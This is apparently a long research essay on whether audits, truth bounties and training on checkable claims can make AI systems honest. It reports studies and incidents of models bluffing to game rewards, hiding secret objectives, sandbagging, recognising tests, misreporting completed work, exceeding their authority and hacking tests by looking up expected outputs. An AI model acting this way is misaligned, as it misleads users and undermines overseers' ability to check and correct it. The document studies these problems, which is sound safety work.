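Under the earlier condition for honesty to pay, d × L > g, a little checking could be enough. Suppose an assistant gives ten million answers a year, and each falsehood in a sponsor's favour earns the seller $2. An auditor who can recognise these falsehoods examines 1,000 answers at random, so d, the chance of catching any one of them, is 1 in 10,000. Honesty then pays if each falsehood the auditor finds costs the seller more than $20,000. At $60 per answer examined, the audit costs $60,000, or 0.6 cents for every answer the assistant gives.

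Audits deter a seller only if it knows that they happen and what the penalty is for failing. But it must not know which answers the auditor will examine. If it can recognise nine audited answers in ten and answer those honestly, the chance of detection, d, falls to 1 in 100,000 and the penalty has to exceed $200,000. If it can recognise all of them, no penalty is large enough. The nursing homes that improved for an inspection and slipped back afterwards knew when they were being watched.

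### A standard for what AI systems assert

An auditor also needs a definition of failure. In *Truthful AI*, Owain Evans and colleagues propose judging AI systems by what they assert, because the harm from a statement is hard to trace and an AI's beliefs are hard to define. Their standard forbids "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements with too high a risk of being false, where an AI system of the day could be expected to notice that risk. Certification bodies would assess systems, adjudicators would rule on challenged statements, and the standard could tighten as systems improved.

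They prefer truthfulness to honesty partly because strong incentives to state falsehoods could produce systems that sincerely represent the falsehoods as true, and such systems would pass an honesty test. If training on sales led a model to represent the Grand as a quiet hotel, MASK would not count the model's claim that the hotel is quiet as a lie.

Joe Collman replied in his essay on truthfulness standards and credibility that such a standard might do more harm than good. If a system still has an incentive to manipulate people, a ban on false statements may only lead it to use other methods. He compares this to forbidding a strong chess program from giving checkmate with its queen, since an ordinary player would still lose in some other way. Users may also trust a certified system more overall and so be less wary of manipulation the certificate doesn't cover.

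*Truthful AI* suggests a partial remedy, asking the system whether its last statement was misleading. Collman objects that a system that knows a user well could save its falsehoods for times when that user won't ask. But he allows that a low detection rate could be enough if the penalties were high, which is how random audits work.

The sponsored-book experiment supports Collman's point about other methods. Models instructed to sell made false claims only slightly more often about sponsored books, so a ban on falsehoods would have left most of their sales technique intact. He has less support for the idea that a standard would make things worse, which he presents only as a possibility.

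### Money behind the claim

A seller could instead stake money on its statements. *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)* (Harper and Bambauer, 2026) describes two such proposals for news and social media. In Marshall Van Alstyne's version, an author puts a "truth bounty" in escrow and forfeits it if the claim proves false. Yonathan Arbel and Michael Gilbert add a procedure that would let anyone contest a claim for a period such as a year. Challengers would pay a fee of a few percent of the bounty, to discourage frivolous complaints.

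Suppose a developer put $1,000 behind each figure its system published, to be paid to anyone who successfully challenged it. If a challenge required a $50 fee and $100 worth of research time, it would be profitable on average whenever the chance of winning was above 15%. Strangers would then have a reason to check figures for everyone else. This wouldn't work for the investment memo because it is private and only the fund could challenge it.

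Van Alstyne's research suggests that people share more accurate information when they have money at stake. Listeners also trust guaranteed claims more, even false ones that no one has challenged yet.

In the companion article *Truth Markets and Their Discontents*, Harper and Bambauer (2026) doubt that people will agree on who should judge, or that most of them want the truth enough to pay for it. They note that many claims are neither simply true nor simply false. For example, the claim that cancer deaths are rising is true of the raw numbers but not after adjusting for age. No arbitrator could rule on the memo's sentence about weighing cost, or on its recommendation to buy. Sellers would therefore guarantee mainly what customers can already check. A developer could get around this by guaranteeing an error rate, for instance that an independent check of a sample of reports will find false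 claims of completed work in no more than 2% of them.

### Who pays the auditor

A guaranteed rate is only as reliable as the sample used to measure it, and the person taking the sample may have a reason to please the seller. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year randomized study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues compared this system with a reformed one across 473 plants. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. According to independent measurements, 59% did.

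For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the researchers tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the researchers introduced most of these changes together, the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants.

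AI testing looks more like the unreformed system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, states that the company ran most of the tests itself. Anthropic also engages its own outside testers. Unlike a polluting plant, a developer has one reason to want accurate results, because it uses them to improve its product. The *System Card* also reports some unflattering findings, so in-house tests are not simply advertising.

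### A model withheld before release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests, and in some of them it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also exceeded its authority without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work to users. Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the decision, did not name them. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at complex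 tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them.

This is a problem for the argument because the fault lay partly in the model's account of its own work, which premise 3 lists among the things customers can rarely check. No customer had yet used the model, either. A developer that cared only about complaints would have seen better work and released the model.

The argument allows for developers that act out of concern for safety or fear of regulators, and OpenAI had reasons of both kinds. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate hearing on rogue AI was due that week. Sales may also have played a part, since customers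 notice when an agent uses a service without permission. None of these accounts specifies how much each fault counted. But competition gave OpenAI a reason to go ahead with the release, because Anthropic launched a rival model the same day.

Other developers have released models after bad results. xAI's safety framework limited the MASK lying rate to 50%. According to a critic's post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company then released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a rate of 71.9%, arguing that few people would use it as a general assistant. For Grok 4.5, xAI describes the rate as a "release indicator" rather than a pass/fail result.

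Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 although it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. But it was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, a fault that customers are more likely to discover. The three companies' results make the GPT-6.1 decision look like one company's choice under unusual scrutiny, and developers remain free to decide otherwise. The results aren't comparable, so they can't show that OpenAI has the strictest standard.

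### Models that recognise the test

The audit calculation assumed that the seller can't recognise an audit, but the seller's model sometimes can. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on another Anthropic report, notes that Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than recent models had. Anthropic responded by trying the model internally and by testing it in environments that the company believed the model couldn't distinguish from real work. When Anthropic suppressed an earlier model's internal representation of being tested, that model, Opus 4.7, became more deceptive. A good score may therefore partly reflect how a model behaves when it suspects a test.

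Hidden behaviour could become harder to find. Anthropic rates Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Work that testers don't think to include

MASK tests for explicit falsehoods about facts with a known answer. Ren and colleagues deliberately left out omissions and matters of opinion, which make up shaded judgment, so the reply that played down the founder's losses on her meal kits would pass. The benchmark also uses short scripted situations, while Greenblatt encountered misleading reports mostly on long, unusual tasks.

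Developers can test more by using AI systems as testers, but systems with similar training may miss the same errors. The blogger thezvi observes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that most of Anthropic's report on that model is Claude evaluating Claude. Greenblatt found that a model's report sometimes misleads the AI reviewer as well.

A reviewer can check some claims against a log, however persuasive the report is, but has much less to go on when judging whether an analysis is sound. Testers can measure how well the reviewer catches errors by planting 100 and counting how many it finds. But if the model was trained on a similar reviewer's scores, the errors left in its work will tend to be ones that such a reviewer misses, so the planted errors may be much easier to find than the real ones.

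## Why training on checkable claims could spread honesty or stop short

If testers and reviewers miss some errors, a model's honesty about unchecked statements depends on what it learns from the checked ones. Suppose a developer checks every revenue figure, formula and citation that an AI system produces in training, and rewards only the correct ones. A system could earn the full reward by following either of two rules:

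- **The honest rule:** state what I represent as true.
- **The checker rule:** state what the checker would accept.

An AI system trained on checkable claims could learn an honest rule, which is to say what it represents as true, or a checker rule, which is to say what checkers will accept. For last year's revenue, both rules give the figure in the annual report. They differ only on statements that nobody checks. If the system represents a freight company as a poor investment, but readers of memos tend to accept "buy", the honest rule produces a warning and the checker rule produces a recommendation to buy. The rewards are identical under both rules, so the developer can't tell from the rewards which one the system has learned.

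Whether honesty carries over from checked to unchecked claims depends on which rule training produces. In the earlier model of two competing tasks, a developer whose training produces the honest rule also gets honesty about unchecked claims without extra effort.

### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

The best-known account of this problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organization. The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond by operating a vault's machinery. Its plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge each plan by what the vault's camera would show. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts the camera's picture. The developers add another part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such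 as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

Eliciting Latent Knowledge considers training a "reporter" to answer questions about what a predictor model knows, using scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's own understanding of the scene into words. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching a video of the scene would believe and answers with that.

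| Scene | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody enters | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Training: a thief clumsily covers the camera, then takes the diamond | Obvious tampering | No | No |
| Later: a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

In the last scene, the predictor could hardly forecast the picture correctly without representing the swap in some form. So the system contains the true answer, but the human simulator doesn't report it.

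The two reporters fit perfect training data equally well, but labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 100 scenes out of 10,000, the human simulator copies their mistakes and matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches 9,900. More careful labelling removes this advantage, but it doesn't give the translator one.

Accurate labels can also penalise honesty. If a model represents the wrong date as true and answers with it, a grader with the right date will mark down its honest answer. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), which trained models to admit false answers, found that the honesty mostly stopped spreading when the trained admissions matched the facts but not what the model represented as true.

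In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no method of training on feedback based only on an AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather, and its developers have readings of temperature, rain and wind but not sunshine, so they can directly grade its answers about rain but not about sunshine. Such training could still usually produce an honest system, and the theorem does not cover methods that look inside the model.

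The writers of the 2021 report also reject a training method as soon as they can describe one conceivable system on which it would fail, even if such a system is unlikely. Paul Christiano, one of the three writers, estimated a roughly 50% chance that some method would meet this standard.

Even a method that worked would not cover everything in the investment memo. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano gives the example of an AI that buys a share because it expects a merger. He wants it to tell him about the merger, but he isn't asking it to explain its decision. A system that was honest in this sense would give the analyst its real view of the freight company. But it could honestly say "I weighed cost most heavily" only if it represented what it weighed, and the experiments on introspection give little reason to assume that it does.

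### Why honesty might spread

Christiano describes a common hope among machine learning researchers that models will naturally learn to answer honestly. A model that follows this rule can use the same procedure for every question, which is to put what it represents into words. If it instead learns to give the answers a checker would accept, it also has to predict what the checker knows, notices and gets wrong. If training favours simpler rules, it should favour the honest one.

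This assumes that translating the model's representations into words is easy. Christiano and colleagues point out that translation can take more and more computation as an AI becomes stranger, while simulating a person takes the same amount. An AI that represented a room as a collection of atoms would need a lot of calculation to say how many people were in it. Language models learn from human writing, so their concepts may be close enough to ours that translation takes little computation. But the same training gives them a lot of practice at predicting what people will write, so they may already have most of what the checker rule requires.

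Developers can make the checker rule harder to follow by adding checks for consistency. In a discussion under *experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano considers an experiment in which researchers would reward a model for correct answers about the grammar and word meanings of French sentences. They would pretend they couldn't judge tone, and would require only that answers about it be plausible and consistent. Bilingual people would then grade those answers. Christiano argues that each added check rules out more ways of answering badly, until telling the truth may be the easiest way to pass them all.

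A sceptic in the same discussion put the chance of a negative result above 80%. The sceptic argued that complete honesty fits all the checks, but so does being coherent and often inaccurate, or anything in between. Christiano replied that staying coherent under any questioning takes so much work that honesty starts to look easy. His argument is stronger for a developer, who can ask thousands of related questions, than for the analyst, who might ask three. His own report also describes how a dishonest reporter might pass by learning to look consistent under whatever checks people can apply.

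A later proposal had a similar weakness. A direct translator's answers should vary with details that people can't see, so developers could reward answers that vary more. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a dishonest reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick any story that fits the video.

Honesty might also spread because a model can't tell which of its claims the graders will check. Suppose the model opened three of the twelve filings. Admitting this scores 0.7 points. Claiming to have read all twelve scores 1 point, or 0 if the grader checks the log. If the grader checks a random 40% of the logs, the false claim scores 0.6 on average. Honesty then has the higher expected score on every report, including the 60% the grader won't check.

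A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, and those who admit ignorance on one subject may be more candid on others. Rewarding a model for admitting that it doesn't know someone's birthday might therefore make it more candid in general, including when it describes its own work. This assumes that training strengthens a general tendency toward candor rather than a separate habit for each type of question.

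A commenter in the forum discussion *article review discovering latent knowledge burns ye et al* supports this view by arguing that reinforcement learning strengthens the calculations that produced a rewarded answer, rather than searching all possible rules for the one that would score highest. A flaw in the grading therefore doesn't necessarily produce a model that exploits it. For example, a model that starts out honest and never tries a false claim can't be rewarded for one.

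### Why it might stop at the checked claims

The random grader in the example above is a simplification, because the wording of a question often shows whether anyone can check the answer. For example, there is an answer key for "What was revenue last year?" but not for "What mattered most in your decision?" Suppose the grader still looks at 40% of logs overall, but at 70% for short tasks and 10% for long ones, with equal numbers of each. The false claim now earns 0.3 on short tasks and 0.9 on long ones, while the admission still earns 0.7. A model that simply notices a task's length can earn the most by being honest on short tasks and lying on long ones.

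In this case, a model earns more reward by having separate habits for claims graders can check and claims they can't. The argument from simplicity then holds only if the simplicity of a single rule outweighs the extra 0.2 points that two habits earn on every long task. Without that extra reward, simplicity could be enough to favor the single rule, so much depends on whether graders give higher rewards to false claims they can't check. The flattery of GPT-4o and the overstated reports in K-Bench suggest that they sometimes do.

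*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using a model's ability to recognise how closely someone is checking it. During training, the developer tells the model how strong the oversight is, on a scale from weak to strong. Once the model is in use, the developer asks for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would reward. The method therefore also depends on carry-over, because the model must extend the pattern to an evaluator it did not encounter in training.

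Good behaviour so far is weak evidence about whether training on checkable claims makes a model honest in general or only when it can be checked. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that supervising a system is much easier when a person can read what it did and judge it directly. Developers have had most of their success in cases where both kinds of model would give the same answers.

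### A reward that can teach bluffing

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when a reward of this kind teaches a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, a model receives a short Python function that may contain a bug and answers either "buggy" or "correct". If it answers "buggy", it also supplies an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm the failure by running the function. No set of tests can fully confirm a "correct" answer.

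The reward pays b for "correct", whether or not that is true. It pays r for a bug report that the checker accepts and nothing for one that it rejects. Let p be the chance that the checker accepts a report on a faulty function. Calling the faulty function correct is a bluff that always earns b, while reporting a bug earns p × r on average. Honest reports therefore pay better when

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

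One of their models, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 billion parameters, started with p = 0.735. If r is 1, the outcome depends on b:

| Pay for an unchecked "correct" (b) | Average pay for a bug report (p × r) | Ratio | What pays better on a faulty function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.735 | 1.23 | Reporting the bug |
| 0.9 | 0.735 | 0.82 | Bluffing |

The model's ability and the checker are the same in both rows. The only change is that the developer gives a higher reward for a reassuring answer that nobody can verify. In the earlier example of a model that skips the hard part of a task, trying earned a reward of 0.4 and skipping earned 0.8, a ratio of 0.5.

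The training method compares eight answers to the same question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Suppose four of the eight bluff and four report a bug. With b at 0.9, the expected average is about 0.82, and bluffs earn more than that, so they become more common. With b at 0.6, the average is about 0.67, and bug reports earn more than that, so they become more common instead. If all eight answers bluff, there is no bug report to reinforce, so training can't restore bug-finding in a model that has stopped trying. Likewise, it can't teach bluffing to a model that never bluffs, which supports the forum commenter's point.

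Bottman and Oblomkov fixed b at 0.3 and varied r, but two of their runs had ratios close to those in the table. At 0.80, the model soon stopped reporting bugs altogether. At 1.25, the share of faulty functions it called buggy also fell to zero, from 66%, but climbed back to 39% by the end of training. The formula predicts the right direction in both cases, but not the early fall at 1.25.

The fall comes from the correct functions, which made up half of the training set. Training the model to answer "correct" on those also made it answer "correct" on faulty functions. This effect faded once the model had settled on "correct" for the correct functions. When the researchers trained on faulty functions alone, at the same ratio of 1.25, the fall disappeared, but the model then called every function buggy, including the correct ones.

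This matters for the argument about carry-over because a verdict, rather than a habit of telling the truth, spread from one kind of case to the other in these runs.

### How training changes the odds

The ratio can change during training because the checker rewards only real bugs. This reinforces successful searches, so the model gets better at finding bugs and p rises. But if the ratio starts below 1, training also replaces searches with bluffs. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. With b at 0.9 and r at 1, honesty lasts only if p rises from 0.735 to above 0.9 before the model stops searching.

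One test of the idea used logic puzzles, in which a model decides whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. Training rewarded the model for answering "it follows" even without a valid proof, but rewarded "it doesn't follow" only with a demonstration that the checker accepted. All four runs that started at a ratio of 0.95 recovered, and the model ended up giving the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where the conclusion didn't follow. During these runs, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which lifted the ratio above 1. Four comparison runs rewarded "it doesn't follow" at random, and all four collapsed into bluffing. The average reward for that answer was the same at the start in both sets of runs, so the difference came from the checking.

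A developer can also start by rewarding the model only for verified answers. On harder puzzles, models trained from the beginning at a ratio of 0.92 ended between 20% and 47% honest. A model that first trained on verified answers alone, then received the same rewards as the others, ended between 78% and 82% honest. Its p was higher by then, so the same rewards gave it a ratio of 1.07.

Raising r too far also fails. At a ratio of 3, the Qwen model called only 45% of correct functions correct, down from 80% before training, and a Microsoft model, Phi-3.5-mini, fell from 74% to 52%. The models gained nothing from these false alarms, since no input can expose a bug in a correct function. The strong reward for finding real bugs had made them more likely to call any function buggy. At a ratio of 2, both models still judged correct functions about as well as before training, and the researchers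 estimate that the false alarms start to increase at about 2.2 for these two models. A developer trying to make an AI system franker about problems in company filings could reward proven problems too heavily and get a system that reports problems that don't exist.

The models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and were trained for at most 200 steps on logic puzzles, short functions and school mathematics. Each result on code comes from a single run. Bottman and Oblomkov state that nobody has tested the threshold on larger models or open-ended tasks. They also did not test whether a model that stayed honest about bugs became more honest about anything else. The comparison of p × r with b is so simple that it probably matters in larger systems too, but the exact thresholds may differ.

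### What a bluffing model still represents

A model that bluffs on logic puzzles might have lost the ability to tell whether a conclusion follows, in which case it would be mistaken rather than dishonest. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They fitted it before reinforcement learning, on the easier set of puzzles, and then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. Given one puzzle where the conclusion followed and one where it did not, the probe ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. The models still represented the difference, although their answers no longer showed it.

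This is good news for anyone hoping to check a model's honesty from its internal activity, but training had shifted that activity, so most of the puzzles where the conclusion did not follow now scored on the wrong side of the probe's original cut-off. A lie detector using that cut-off would have agreed with the models' false verdicts on between 55% and 98% of those puzzles. An auditor could correct the cut-off with a fresh set of puzzles whose answers she knew, but she would have no such set for claims that nobody can check.

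## Experiments on whether trained honesty carries over

An experiment on whether trained honesty carries over has to score the model's answers, so it can only use claims that someone knows to be true or false. Researchers therefore test the model on claims that they can check but that its training never checked. The test is more informative the more these claims differ from the trained ones. If a developer trains a model on the revenue of 2,000 companies and tests it on another 100, the claims are new but of the same kind. Asking the model which filings it opened tests a different kind of claim, which an analyst using the model cannot check but a researcher with the model's log can.

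### Admitting a slip, then admitting a secret

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan tested honesty in settings very different from those they had trained it in. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 385 high-school questions on 12 subjects, each with a right and a wrong answer. Each question appeared in two short conversations, making 770 training samples. The model gave the right answer in one conversation and the wrong answer in the other. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied truthfully. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on both the answer and the follow-up reply, so it learned to make occasional mistakes and to admit them when asked.

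The researchers then gave the model four tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors. They also instructed it to book only American Airlines, although those flights cost far more, and to keep this secret. In another, it had to secretly keep sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective, and asked the same of copies that had none.

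The answers were scored by F1, which combines the share of real secrets that the model admits with the share of its admissions that are real, and has a maximum of 1. Ordinary GPT-4.1 denied everything and scored 0. The trained version scored 0.98 and confessed to a secret it did not have in at most 1% of cases. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of each secret objective from the trained model, and none from the ordinary one. Giving the model an innocent cover story made no difference on three of the four tasks.

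The trained model still completed the objectives about as often as before, and an AI monitor caught it no more often. A customer would still have got the expensive flights, and would have learned why only if they asked.

The customer could not have checked the model's denial because she can't see its instructions, but the model could read the secret there. There is no similar text against which a model could check the memo's claim "I weighed cost most heavily", and Li, Phuong and Tan warn that their results might not apply to objectives a model acquires in training.

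Another possible explanation for the confessions is that training only made the model less obedient, since it had orders to keep the secret. When the developer's instructions conflicted with the user's, the trained model followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%. The researchers think this contributed but was probably not the main cause. An 11-point drop looks too small to explain a rise from 0 to 0.98.

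A control experiment helps clarify what carried over. The researchers picked very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer, so what the model represented as true differed from the facts. When the training samples followed the facts, the model had to call its usual answer false, and most of the effect on hidden objectives vanished. When the samples followed what the model represented as true, it called its usual wrong answer true and the right answer false. Much of the effect then returned, even though these statements were factually wrong.

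That weakens the hope that customers' complaints will spread honesty, because complaints, like answer keys, are based on the facts rather than on what the model represents as true. The two mostly coincide on high-school questions, which may be why the 770 samples worked.

The mistakes also had to be the model's own. When the researchers put the wrong answers into the conversation and trained GPT-4.1 only on the admissions, it revealed no details of any hidden objective.

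### Five settings in which models lie

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used conditions close to those in premise 3. The researchers wanted methods for cases where nobody can check the answers, so they trained on unrelated conversations instead of examples of honest or dishonest answers from the settings they tested. In one conversation, a model playing a car mechanic has instructions to play down dangerous faults and tells a driver that a grinding brake is normal. When the driver asks whether the advice was honest, the model admits that it was not.

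This training raised the average rate of honest answers across five settings from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that called for honesty raised it to 65%. Training on code or ordinary web text had a clearly smaller effect, so the gain was not simply due to the models forgetting how to lie.

| What the model lies about | Why it lies | Honesty after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, in the MASK benchmark | Its assigned role rewards the lie | Near or above 80% |
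| Multiple-choice answers | The user hints at a harmful purpose | Near or above 80% |
| A secret instruction written in code | Anthropic trained it to obey the instruction and deny it | Near or above 80% |
| Mathematics it can do | Anthropic trained it to do badly without a password | 58% |
| Its own hidden goal | Anthropic trained it to pursue the goal and conceal it | 36% with honesty training, 10% with prompts alone |

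The last row comes closest to testing an AI system's account of its own motives, and honesty carried over to it least. The model in that row was based on Claude Haiku 3.5, which is older and smaller than the model used for the other rows. Wang and colleagues are unsure how well it knows its own goal, so 36% may be close to the best possible result or far below it. The good score on MASK is weaker evidence that honesty carried over, because some of the training conversations closely resembled that test.

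They also found that simply asking the hidden-goal model four times with a suitable prompt produced at least one honest answer about as often as asking the best-treated version once. This would help an auditor who can confirm a confession, but an analyst who got one confession and three denials and couldn't check them wouldn't know which to believe.

### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method meant to remove the incentive to lie. A version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request, then writes a confession that lists what the request demanded, whether the answer met each demand, and any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore receives more reward than one that cheats and hides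 it.

One test required a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but did not get the lengths right. In its confession, the model admitted that it had tried and failed to meet the word counts.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. If that is a share of all cases, as the definition suggests, readers also need the rate of misbehaviour to work out how often the model hid it. For example, a model that misbehaved in 20% of cases and failed to confess in 4.4% would have hidden 22% of its misbehaviour.

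In an experiment more relevant to uncheckable claims, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The weak grader's scores for the answers rose while a stronger grader's scores fell. The confessions, however, became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. OpenAI attributes this to truthful reports being easier to write than coherent invented ones, an explanation similar to Christiano's argument about added checks.

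In this method the reward model scores how well a confession supports its conclusions. Scoring doesn't require knowing whether the answer met the demands, so developers could train confessions about work they can't check. The tests, however, covered behaviour that OpenAI could grade. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept and reports that almost all of the missed confessions came from confusion, such as a model not recognising its own mistake. A system that leans towards "buy" without representing the lean as a fault would therefore not confess it.

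The gain in honesty was also limited to the confessions, which improved while the answers got worse. The analyst would benefit only if the seller showed her the confession along with the memo. But a list of the memo's failings, like links to the cited passages, would prompt complaints she would otherwise never have made.

### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, trained models to estimate in advance how likely they were to answer a question correctly. Their method has two stages:

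1. The model answers each of about 560,000 questions 20 times. It then learns to predict how often its answers agree with one another, which needs no answer key.
2. The researchers correct these predictions with 1,000 questions whose answers they have checked.

They measured how well the estimates separated questions that the model, Qwen2.5-7B, would get right from those it would get wrong. The score is the chance that a question it would get right receives a higher estimate than one it would get wrong, so guessing scores 50%. On five sets of questions absent from training, the two-stage method averaged 84.5%, compared with 77.3% for training on the 1,000 checked answers alone.

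The researchers then tested the model on multiple-choice questions, a format it had not trained on. Training on checked answers alone gave worse estimates than the two-stage method, even with all 560,000 answers. As in the control experiment with GPT-4.1, training that drew on the model's own state generalized further than training on the facts alone.

These questions were new, but they all had known answers, so they could be checked. The model gave its estimate as a number, through an added output. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model trained this way would also write "I'm certain" less often in a memo, or give better forecasts.

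### Hints that the training never used

Developers can also try to make explanations reflect what produced the answer without rewarding honesty. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, kept rewarding only correct answers but changed how training updates the model. In their most successful version, only the model's written reasoning directly shaped each weight update. This makes it harder for the model to learn a shortcut from question to answer that bypasses the reasoning.

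Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it on 1,000 new problems with wrong hints added. It followed the hints as often as a model with ordinary training did, so the method did not make it harder to mislead. However, by the looser of two measures, the hint showed up in its reasoning in about 90% of the cases where it followed it. Under ordinary training, both measures fell as training went on. The two models were equally accurate on problems without hints.

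The tested kind of claim was new to this model, and an ordinary reader could not have checked it, because only the researchers knew which answers the hint had changed. It resembles "I weighed cost most heavily" more closely than any confession about a written instruction does. But the test still used mathematics, and the trace of the hint appeared in the model's reasoning, which the customer may never read. Showing the hint's value is also less than admitting to having relied on it.

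The same methods had a similar effect on cheating. Jia and colleagues rewarded models for repairing faulty programs if the repaired programs passed visible tests. The models learned to write programs that looked up the expected outputs. These programs passed almost all the visible tests and about 32% of the hidden ones. Under ordinary training, the models described a genuine repair in their reasoning and almost never mentioned the lookup. Three of the four new methods made them disclose it much more often, but none stopped the cheating.

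### When nobody rewards the admission

Premise 4 implies that developers mostly reward correct results. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, measured how such a reward affects a model that already admits its failures. The model played Countdown, an arithmetic game in which it must combine four numbers to reach a target, and a program checked the result. The training rewarded correct solutions and ignored whatever the model wrote about its failures.

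The researchers ran the same training 20 times, changing only the random choices and the order of the exercises. The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. The starting model had admitted 67.7% of its failures, and ten of the trained models admitted a larger share while ten admitted a smaller one. Rewarding correct answers changed honesty about failure very little on average, but how honest any one model became depended largely on chance.

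Very small differences affected the outcome. When the researchers kept the random choices fixed and changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding, the share of admitted failures ranged from 19% to 85%.

The cause does not seem to be specific to honesty. Feng and colleagues taught a model to say "Thanks for the question" with no rule for when to say it, and after further training it used the phrase anywhere from never to 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to say it, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end. Training reliably preserved the behaviour only when the examples tied it to a clear cue.

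For customers this is worse than a failure to carry over to a different task, because the admissions were about the same task the model had trained on, and a program could have checked every one. The 20 models were hard to tell apart by how many problems they solved, but the share of their failures that came with a false claim of success ranged from 9% to 28%. Across 19 runs of a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, that share ranged from 2% to 59%.

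Penalising the model for drifting away from its starting behaviour on failed answers made its admission rate vary less. The standard deviation fell from 19 points to 9 in the smaller model, which solved somewhat fewer problems, and from 28 to 9 in the larger one, which solved slightly more. The larger model's false claims of success also fell, from 27% of failures to 14%. The penalty preserves whatever honesty the model had at the start, so the model has to be made honest beforehand.

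These were small models on artificial tasks, and brief tests with models from Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi families did not show the same large spread. The spread makes single training runs hard to interpret, including several of the successes above.

### Dishonesty that spreads

Training a model to give false answers can also make it worse at reporting whether those answers are true. Li, Phuong and Tan trained another version of GPT-4.1 on only the first half of their quiz conversations, so that it learned to give some wrong answers but not to admit them. When asked afterwards whether its answers were true, it was right 72% of the time, down from 99%; guessing would score 50%. However, the version trained on the whole conversations did no worse than ordinary GPT-4.1 on three difficult tests of science, mathematics and general expertise, at least when told to reason step by step.

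Models can also generalise from exploiting a grader. The hidden-goal model that Wang and colleagues used was trained on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Anthropic then trained it to exploit 47 of them. In tests unlike its training, the model generally tried to please reward models. A developer whose graders have some known blind spots may therefore get a model that looks for others. OpenAI likewise warns that shortcuts learned in training can sometimes turn into worse behaviour in use. In the best-known work on such spread, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, and again in *Nature* in 2026, that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave broadly. In Bottman and Oblomkov's runs, the verdict "correct" spread from sound functions to faulty ones.

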